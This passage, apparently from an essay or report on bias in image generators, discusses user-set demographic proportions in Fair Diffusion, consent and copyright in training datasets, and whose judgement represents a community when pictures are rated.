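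Leaving the choice to the user allows for the different purposes of pictures. A historian may want the actual proportions, a recruiter may want equal ones, and a campaigner may want to over-represent a group temporarily to draw attention to it. Fair Diffusion allows all of these. However, most people will never change a setting, so the developer still chooses what they see. A user can also choose to exclude a group, and Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that their tool could amplify bias as easily as reduce it.

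These answers suit different prompts. A picture of a historical event should match the facts about who was there. When a prompt names a community, that community's judgement should carry the most weight. No target is neutral for a prompt like "a doctor". A developer can reasonably choose equal shares as the default if users can see that choice and change it.

### Consent and who speaks for a community

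Calls for wider inclusion usually imply collecting more pictures of the people who are missing, but few people whose photographs are on the web agreed to have them used to train an image generator. This lack of consent matters most for groups that exposure could harm most. A gay couple in a country hostile to gay people may have good reason to keep their photographs offline, and their absence from a dataset then protects them. Balancing an existing dataset needs no new pictures, but it requires software to label the gender or ethnicity of people who never agreed to that either.

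The community collections handle consent and copyright unevenly. Liu and colleagues published links to pictures whose copyright they do not own, and they acknowledge that their method does not address the non-consensual use of images to train Stable Diffusion. The disability organisations had a contract and were paid, obtained consent from the people photographed or their guardians, and control who can use the pictures. But a few hundred photographs can only be used to adjust or evaluate a model already trained on billions. Using AI-generated pictures, as Malakouti and colleagues did, avoids photographing anyone new but relies on models trained on other people's photographs.

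It may also be unclear whom a consenting organisation represents. The leader of the Kenyan organisation for blind people consulted more than 50 people over three months, on behalf of more than 3,000 learners. That is far more consultation than most datasets involve, yet the scorer learned from one person's ratings. Using more raters doesn't remove the problem. Liu and colleagues combined their participants' rankings into a consensus, and warn that this can treat an insightful minority view like a random answer. A national panel may likewise outvote a region or a religious minority that the pictures misrepresent. Keeping separate ratings for such groups would at least let a developer see the disagreement before deciding which pictures to filter out.
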